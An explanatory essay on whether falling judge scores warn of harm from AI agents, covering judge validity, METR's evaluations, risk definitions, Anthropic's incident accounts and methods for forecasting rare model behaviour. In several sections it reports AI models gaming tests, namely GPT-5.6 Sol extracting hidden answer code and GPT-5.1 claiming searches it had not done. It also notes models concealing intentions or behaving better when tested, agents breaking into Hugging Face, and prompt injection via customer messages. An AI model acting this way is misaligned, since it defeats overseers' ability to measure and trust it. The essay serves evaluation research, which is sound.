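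The main comparison in the new analysis has only ten trials in which the agents shared messages, all from one experimental setup, and no human has checked the new labels. The agents' instructions also encouraged them to point out conflicts, although the increase in reported errors persisted in later trials without that encouragement.

The results for asserted errors were less clear in later trials with the original instructions. With 40 trials per condition and two Claude models as judges, asserted errors fell by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree that the agent had asserted the false value, but rose by 1.6 points if one judge's verdict was enough. Without the encouragement to point out conflicts, asserted errors fell under both rules. The evidence that the original score mixed two things is therefore stronger than the evidence that sharing messages has no effect on asserted errors.

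### Patches that pass the tests

Replacing the judge with code doesn't guarantee validity either, because the code may check only part of what people want. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, published a comparison of automated tests with working programmers' judgement.

Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 patches that AI models wrote for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI retired in February 2026. The patches were for three projects and came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025. The benchmark scores a patch by running tests, whereas the maintainers decided whether they would accept it, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

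To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. An approval rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. On average, the approval rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward.

Some patches that passed the tests didn't fix the reported problem, and some broke other parts of the software. Others worked but fell short of the project's standards, for example because the code was long-winded. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of patches that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63 out of 95. METR describes the progress between these models as mostly better code quality, which the tests don't measure.

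METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the work. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The adjustment assumes that the maintainers reject good patches equally often whether a person or a model wrote them.

The evidence for a gap between test scores and maintainers' approval rates is much stronger than the evidence that the gap changes over time. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The data therefore don't show whether a chart of test scores would have misrepresented the rate of progress.

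### Three scores for the same runs

Sometimes the result depends on a rule for unusual cases, even when the runs and the grader stay the same. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The main result of such a test is a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, not by how long the model runs.

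Sol cheated in more of its runs than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three different rules for handling the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
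|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that counting cheating as failure, METR's usual practice, puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success puts the result far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

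The three rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task without cheating, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. Leaving out the runs where it cheated assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. It also left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

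The shop faces the same choice if its agent marks a ticket as resolved without sending the refund. The team should write down how it will score such runs before it sees the results, and use the same rule throughout the series. It should also plot the number of these runs separately, because a rise in cheating matters to someone concerned about harm whichever way it moves the average.

### Four assumptions about judges

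Chehbouni and colleagues challenge four assumptions behind the use of judges. Their position paper draws on a selective reading of other studies, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

The first assumption is that a judge can replace human raters. Testing this requires a sound human standard, but researchers often define the same quality differently. For SummEval, a popular set of summaries, human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. Later studies of judges used other definitions or scales, or had the judge score one summary at a time. Agreement between human and judge scores is hard to interpret when the people and the judge were given different tasks.

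Using models as judges also assumes that they are capable evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges sometimes replace the given criterion with their own interpretation, or confuse one quality with another. In one study of safety judges, small changes to harmful outputs led a judge to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. This is a serious problem for any measure of agent safety that depends on a judge. Judges' explanations of their scores offer limited reassurance, because researchers have mostly checked whether the explanations sound sensible, not whether they describe how the judge reached its verdict.

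Developers increasingly use the same models to create training data, train new models and test them. Judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, so a new model can pick up a judge's preferences during training and then score higher on the test because of them. This weakens another assumption developers make, that judges make it safe to evaluate on a much larger scale.

The last assumption is that judges are cheap. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges usually cost less than human raters, but they want researchers to consider other effects, such as lost work for the raters and the energy the models use. These effects matter for society but have little bearing on whether the shop's score is accurate.

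### The case for using judges anyway

Without a judge, most of the shop's runs would get no verdict. If a person needs five minutes to read a trace, 200 traces a day take nearly 17 hours. Even a mediocre judge can find failures that nobody would otherwise have looked for, and a reviewer can then confirm them. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves see value in judges that allow longer and more realistic evaluations, or spare people from reading disturbing material.

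The shop also doesn't need an accurate absolute score to notice a decline. An uncorrected score still falls when the agent gets worse, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

The defence assumes constant error rates, so it works best between updates. The assumption is reasonable if the payment provider has an outage, because the agent and its style of writing stay the same. It is much less safe when the shop installs a new model, and in Rodrigues's experiment, just letting the agents read each other's messages changed the error rates.

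### When the score becomes a target

Using the score to make decisions can also lower its validity. If the shop tries many prompts for its agent and keeps the one with the highest score, it selects for whatever raises the score, which includes the judge's errors as well as good work.

The size of the effect depends on how much each varies. Say the prompts differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and in how much the judge overrates them with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the share of a score advantage that reflects real quality is, on average,

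1² / (1² + 2²) = 20%

A prompt that scores 5 points above average would then be only about 1 point better than average. Scoring more runs wouldn't help, because the judge would overrate that prompt every time.

The problem tends to grow with each round of selection. The team finds the easy improvements early, but may still be able to raise the score with longer or more confident replies. A link between score and quality that held for ordinary versions of the agent can disappear among versions chosen for their high scores. This effect, often called Goodhart's law, can occur without anyone intending to deceive.

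Training an agent on a judge's scores has the same effect on a larger scale, because training tries far more variations than a team could test by hand. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that developers may end up optimising a safety metric instead of safety itself.

A warning signal is especially vulnerable because a model can improve its score by hiding a fault instead of correcting it. In its report on Sol, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because such training could pressure the model to conceal its intentions. METR also says it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

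The shop can protect its chart by keeping at least one measure that it never uses to make decisions about prompts or training. Human labels on a random sample of runs are the best choice. If the judge's score rises over several releases while the human pass rate stays flat, the team has probably been selecting for the judge's errors. A second judge with its own rubric costs less but gives weaker protection, because different models often make the same mistakes.

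## Whether a falling score gives warning before harm

Even a score that tracks quality perfectly measures only quality. The argument's last premise is that the score falls before harm occurs, and testing this premise requires a definition of risk.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? They write each answer as a scenario s with a probability p and an amount of damage x. The risk is the whole list:

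R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

A short list for the refund agent might look like this, with made-up figures.

| Scenario | Chance per run | Damage | Average damage per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt or confusing reply | 1 in 20 | $1 | 5 cents |
| Refund promised but not sent | 1 in 50 | $5 | 10 cents |
| Refund to an impostor | 1 in 2,000 | $100 | 5 cents |
| Leak of all customer records | 1 in 10 million | $2 million | 20 cents |

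The leak accounts for half of the average damage of 40 cents a run, and at 2,000 runs a day it would happen about once in 14 years. If an update made the leak ten times as likely, the average damage would rise to $2.20 a run, while the pass rate would fall by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. An update that eliminated curt replies would raise the pass rate by 5 points but save only 5 cents a run.

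Kaplan and Garrick would object to the last column because they consider it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. The safety metric of Rabanser and colleagues is such a product. Kaplan and Garrick instead plot, for each amount of damage, the chance of at least that much. The shop's curve would start at about 7% for damage of $1 or more and end at 1 in 10 million for $2 million. The pass rate depends almost entirely on the small losses at the left end of that curve.

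They also add an entry for all the scenarios nobody has thought of. Its probability is hard to estimate, but the fact that none of these scenarios has happened yet is always available as evidence.

### Warnings and records of harm

A *leading indicator* is a measure that changes before the harm it is meant to warn of. A count of duplicate payments records harm already done, although it can still help the shop prevent more. The pass rate can be either, depending on the scenario. If the agent promises a refund and doesn't send it, the customer has already lost out by the time the judge reads the trace, so a falling pass rate records that harm. To warn of a leak of customer records, the pass rate would have to fall before the leak happened.

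That requires the score to fall more often before leaks than at other times. It also has to fall early enough:

time from the fall to the harm > detection delay + time to respond

With an alarm at 87%, the shop takes 3.5 days on average to detect a fall to 88%. If the team needs another day to find the cause and withdraw the agent, the warning comes too late to prevent any harm in the first four and a half days.

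A warning can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose serious incidents happen in 1% of weeks. An alarm goes off in the week before 40% of them, but also in 5% of the weeks that no incident follows. After an alarm, the chance of an incident in the following week is

0.40 × 0.01 / (0.40 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 7.5%

An alarm is worth a morning of reading traces, although more than nine in ten are not followed by harm. After a week without an alarm, the chance of harm is 0.6%, so the absence of alarms provides little reassurance.

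The 40% is the crucial figure, and the shop can't realistically measure it. At one incident per hundred weeks, collecting ten would take 19 years, and the shop would have replaced its agent many times by then. Even with ten incidents, if alarms had come before four of them, the 95% interval would run from 12% to 74%.

### Two losses of quality at Anthropic

There is better evidence on the easier question of whether scores detect a loss of quality before users do. By Anthropic's account, they did not in August 2025. Users began reporting worse replies early that month, but the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and fixed a routing error on 4 September.

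The small share of affected requests is enough to explain why an average would have missed the error at first. Suppose 80% of requests normally pass, and the pass rate for misrouted requests is 50 points lower. At 0.8% of traffic, the error lowers the average by 0.4 points. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of scored requests is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.004² ≈ 62,000

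At 200 a day, the shop would need about ten months. In the worst hour, when the error affected 16% of requests, the average score would have been 8 points lower, and about 160 scored requests would have been enough.

A company the size of Anthropic can score 62,000 requests, but a 0.4-point drop would still be hard to interpret. In the earlier example with easy and hard requests, the average falls by as much if the share of hard requests rises from 20% to just over 21%.

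Separate scores for each type of server would have made the error far easier to find. A random sample of 1,250 requests would contain about ten sent to the wrong servers. Five or fewer of those ten would pass only 3% of the time at the normal pass rate of 80%, but 95% of the time if the rate had dropped to 30%. However, someone would have to think of separating the scores by server type before knowing that the servers were the problem.

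The average also understated how many people the error affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so the error affected some users much more than others.

A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. Such a fault barely changes an average grade, but a simple program can count the affected replies. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

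Detecting a decline did not immediately reveal its cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day the load-balancing change spread the routing error, but staff didn't connect the two at once. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback.

Anthropic's account of spring 2026 covers three changes to Claude Code.

| Change | In effect | What the company's tests showed |
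|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | No problem in code reviews or automated tests |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | No regression before release, then a 3% drop in one of a broader set of evaluations |

In the first case, the tests did show a loss of quality. Anthropic thought the loss was acceptable in exchange for shorter waits, but reversed the decision after users said they would rather have the better answers. A more sensitive chart would not have helped, because the disagreement was about how much quality mattered.

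The deleted reasoning was harder to find, partly because two unrelated internal experiments made it difficult to reproduce. Anthropic believes the same fault also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the servers had to reprocess text that they would normally have stored. A chart of cost per session might therefore have shown a change even when the quality scores didn't.

Companies write these accounts about faults that reached users. A fault that an evaluation catches before release causes no complaints, so the company usually has nothing to explain in public. The accounts therefore don't show that evaluations rarely give warning.

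Both accounts also describe losses of quality, and neither shows harm beyond the poor work itself. They therefore don't establish whether a decline in quality comes before more serious harm.

### A single severe act

A lasting decline in quality leaves time to act, because even an alarm on the fourth day can prevent all later failures, but an alarm comes too late if an agent has already done all the damage in one run. According to METR, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

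The best argument for watching the average anyway is that minor and serious failures can have the same cause. Suppose an update makes the agent follow its instructions less closely. It will probably skip many steps harmlessly before it skips an identity check on an impostor. A policy compliance score would then fall before the first expensive mistake, giving the shop time to withdraw the update.

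This argument is much weaker for harm that requires skill. An agent must be able to find and use a password before it can misuse one, and the same ability helps with ordinary tasks. A more capable agent can therefore score higher on average while also being able to do more serious harm. A judge that checks only whether the agent completed the task would pass a successful run even if the agent used a password without permission.

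A falling score can't be relied on to warn of outside attacks either. The first time an agent obeys instructions hidden in a customer's message may be on a day when every other run goes well.

For these scenarios, the shop needs what Kaplan and Garrick call safeguards. In their example, crossing the same ocean is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. A limit on payments reduces the damage from a bad run even if nobody looks at the chart that day. Kaplan and Garrick also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road can avoid it. On that view, monitoring reduces risk to the extent that someone can act on it in time.

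### What a clean record can rule out

The shop can count violations directly instead of waiting for the average to move. Suppose it finds none in 3,000 independent runs. If each run has a probability p of a violation, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 0.1%, which would still allow about 100 violations a day at 100,000 runs a day.

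After n runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, often called the rule of three. To show that the leak in the table is no more likely than 1 in 10 million, the shop would need 30 million runs without a leak, which is 41 years of its entire traffic. The agent, its tasks and its tools would also have to stay the same throughout.

The bound assumes that the shop would notice every violation. In the experiment with overstated claims, the judges' average detection rate was only 31.9%. If the shop's judge has the same rate, a clean record of 3,000 runs gives a bound of about 0.31% instead of 0.1%.

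Sampling can also miss the most severe violations. If the shop scores one run in ten, a single disastrous run has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, and the chart would not reflect it. Checks for the worst violations therefore have to cover every run, which is practical when code can do the checking. For example, a program can compare every refund with the original payment and flag any that goes to a different account.

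### Mostly false flags

Code can't recognise every kind of violation, so suppose a larger service has a judge read all of its 100,000 daily runs. Harm occurs in 1 run in 10,000. The judge catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Type of run | Runs per day | Flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | about 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 flags (0.9%) are right. If half the runs were harmful, as in some test sets, 99% of the same judge's flags would be right. The share of correct flags in a test is therefore a poor guide to the share in live traffic unless harmful runs are equally rare in both.

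Reviewing 1,009 flags a day at five minutes each takes 84 hours. A second judge could screen the flags first. If it had the same error rates as the first judge and made its errors independently, it would keep about 8 of the harmful runs and 10 of the harmless ones, and 45% of the remaining flags would be right. The real figure would probably be lower, since judges' errors tend to overlap.

If harm became twice as common, the average number of flags per day would rise only from about 1,009 to 1,018, while chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 32. The test used in the routing example would take about 78 days to detect the change.

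If reviewers check every flag, they will see the average number of confirmed cases rise from 9 a day to 18. An alarm set at 15 confirmed cases a day would detect that change on the first day 79% of the time, and would go off falsely on about 4% of ordinary days. One day of confirmed cases therefore provides about as much evidence of the change as 78 days of unchecked flags. But each confirmed case is harm that has already happened, so the alarm can warn only of further harm that may follow.

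### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have done harm but didn't, for example because a control blocked it. Near misses are usually more common than harm, so a change in their number can show up sooner.

Suppose the shop's agent tries to exceed the $100 refund limit in 1 of every 1,000 runs, which is twice a day. The payment system blocks all but 1 in 50 of these attempts, so an excessive refund goes through about once every 25 days. An update then triples the attempts to six a day.

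Over three days, the shop would expect 18 attempts instead of 6. An alarm set at 11 attempts would detect the change 97% of the time, and the chance of a false alarm in any three ordinary days would be about 4%. An excessive refund would now go through about once every eight days, so there is a 70% chance that none would have gone through by the end of the third day. The average score would not help detect the change, because the pass rate would fall by only 0.2 points even if the judge counted every attempt as a failure.

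Near misses give warning only of harm that arises in the same way. A count of oversized refunds wouldn't reveal that the agent had begun sending ordinary refunds to impostors. A team that wants to use near misses as a leading indicator therefore has to work out how a failed or interrupted version of each scenario on its list would appear in the records. Some scenarios have no such version. If the agent can read the customer database and send emails without restrictions, nothing blocks a leak, so the first attempt would succeed.

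The count can also rise when the agent's behaviour hasn't got worse. If the shop lowers the limit to $50, for example, the payment system will block more attempts. A drop in the count that wrongly suggests improvement is more dangerous. Under the original limit, an agent that starts splitting a $500 refund into five payments of $100 no longer triggers the control, so the count falls while losses rise. To catch this, the shop has to limit and record the total paid to each customer.

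### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some behaviours are too rare to show up in any of these counts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behaviours from tests in which they had not yet appeared, by estimating how close a model comes to the behaviour on each request.

The *elicitation probability* of a request is the chance that the model produces a given behaviour when it answers the request once. This probability can be small but above zero even if the model refuses the request every time in an ordinary test. Small probabilities add up over many requests. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

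The forecast uses the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) often shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten. Suppose 1 request in 100 exceeds a probability of 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 exceeds 1 in 10,000. With base-10 logarithms, −log Q(n) falls from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. Multiplying n by ten twice more gives 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst request in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test and extends it.

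The forecasts were tested with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the requests instead of the most extreme ones.

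An error of a factor of ten in either direction is large. If the forecast is 1 in 10,000, the true probability could be 1 in 1,000, and a service handling 100,000 requests a day would then see about a hundred events a day instead of ten. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests. The test requests also came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their approach when one fails. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because measuring every possible harmful answer would have taken far more computation.

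Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also use the method for monitoring, by tracking the highest elicitation probability so far and forecasting how much longer the model could run at low risk. This is closer to a leading indicator than anything else described here, because the probability can rise while every actual reply is still harmless. However, their experiments did not include live monitoring.

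To estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 by simple repetition, the shop would have to repeat a single request tens of thousands of times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs far fewer replies because it samples them from an altered, unsafe version of the model. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, and each of those replies is 2,000 times as likely from it as from the original. The original's probability of giving a harmful reply is then 20%/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples, whereas 500 replies from the original would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. But altering a model in this way requires access to its internal workings, which a commercial supplier's customers don't usually have.

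*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event using only the model's replies. The method splits the event into a series of less rare ones. To estimate how often replies become extremely long, a researcher might first find the length that 10% of replies exceed. They would then create new prompts similar to the ones that produced those longer replies, and find the length that 10% of the new replies exceed. If 30% of the replies in the next round reach the target length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

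Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They looked for excessively long replies and, in the ten open-weight models, endless repetition. These behaviours waste money but are much less serious than a security breach. The prompts were sequences of randomly chosen words, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as estimates of how often the behaviours occur in real use. The probabilities are better suited to comparing models under the same conditions.

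### OpenAI's simulated deployments

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour against real use. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A judge then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they ran the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

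The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that gets this right will have a high correlation.

To give early warning, the simulation has to predict how rates will change. When the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the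 rates had hardly changed, so that assumption was hard to beat.

The study includes one case in which scoring could have given warning before a release. GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The team's automated audit found this behaviour when it was later run on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. The result is retrospective and concerns one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for calculator hacking was the least accurate of all, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations compared with 35.2 in real use.

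Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, databases and other systems that change. In a separate test with OpenAI's internal coding agents, a second model simulated the tools' responses. Given the original conversation, the right version of the code and other records, it produced runs that a GPT-5.4 judge could not distinguish from real ones.

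The simulation has a clear advantage over a fixed test set because its runs looked much more like real conversations. A GPT-5.2 judge recognised at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. A model that can tell the difference may behave better when tested, and its test score would then stay high whatever happened in real use.

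For the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. A forecast made before release can't cover changes that happen afterwards, so a team still needs to measure live traffic.

The rarest events remain a problem. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is just under 10%.

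### Official guidance and the response to an alarm

Official bodies have so far offered little advice on turning such measurements into a warning system. Rao and colleagues' NIST report describes the problems of monitoring but does not prescribe methods. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. An average quality score mainly covers functionality, so a team that relies on it alone does not monitor most of these categories.

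Participants in NIST's workshops said they lacked trusted standards for choosing what to measure or which tools to use. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results, even though recording it is extremely important. The report also describes a weak system for sharing information about incidents. Each public database uses its own criteria for what counts as an incident.

Shops could help find out whether a falling score gives warning before harm by sharing their data. A hundred similar shops with one incident each per hundred weeks would together record ten incidents in about ten weeks, while a single shop would take about 19 years. They could then check how often an alarm had come before an incident. They would need to use the same definition of an incident, have comparable scores and be willing to report their failures.

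Another participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitoring system had detected an anomaly. The shop can decide in advance how to respond to a change in each measure. If average quality falls, someone can read the failing traces the next morning. A sharp rise in blocked refunds justifies a faster response, such as holding all refunds for an hour while a person reviews the attempts. If software imposes the hold, the response takes a few seconds instead of a day, and a false alarm delays customers' refunds only briefly.
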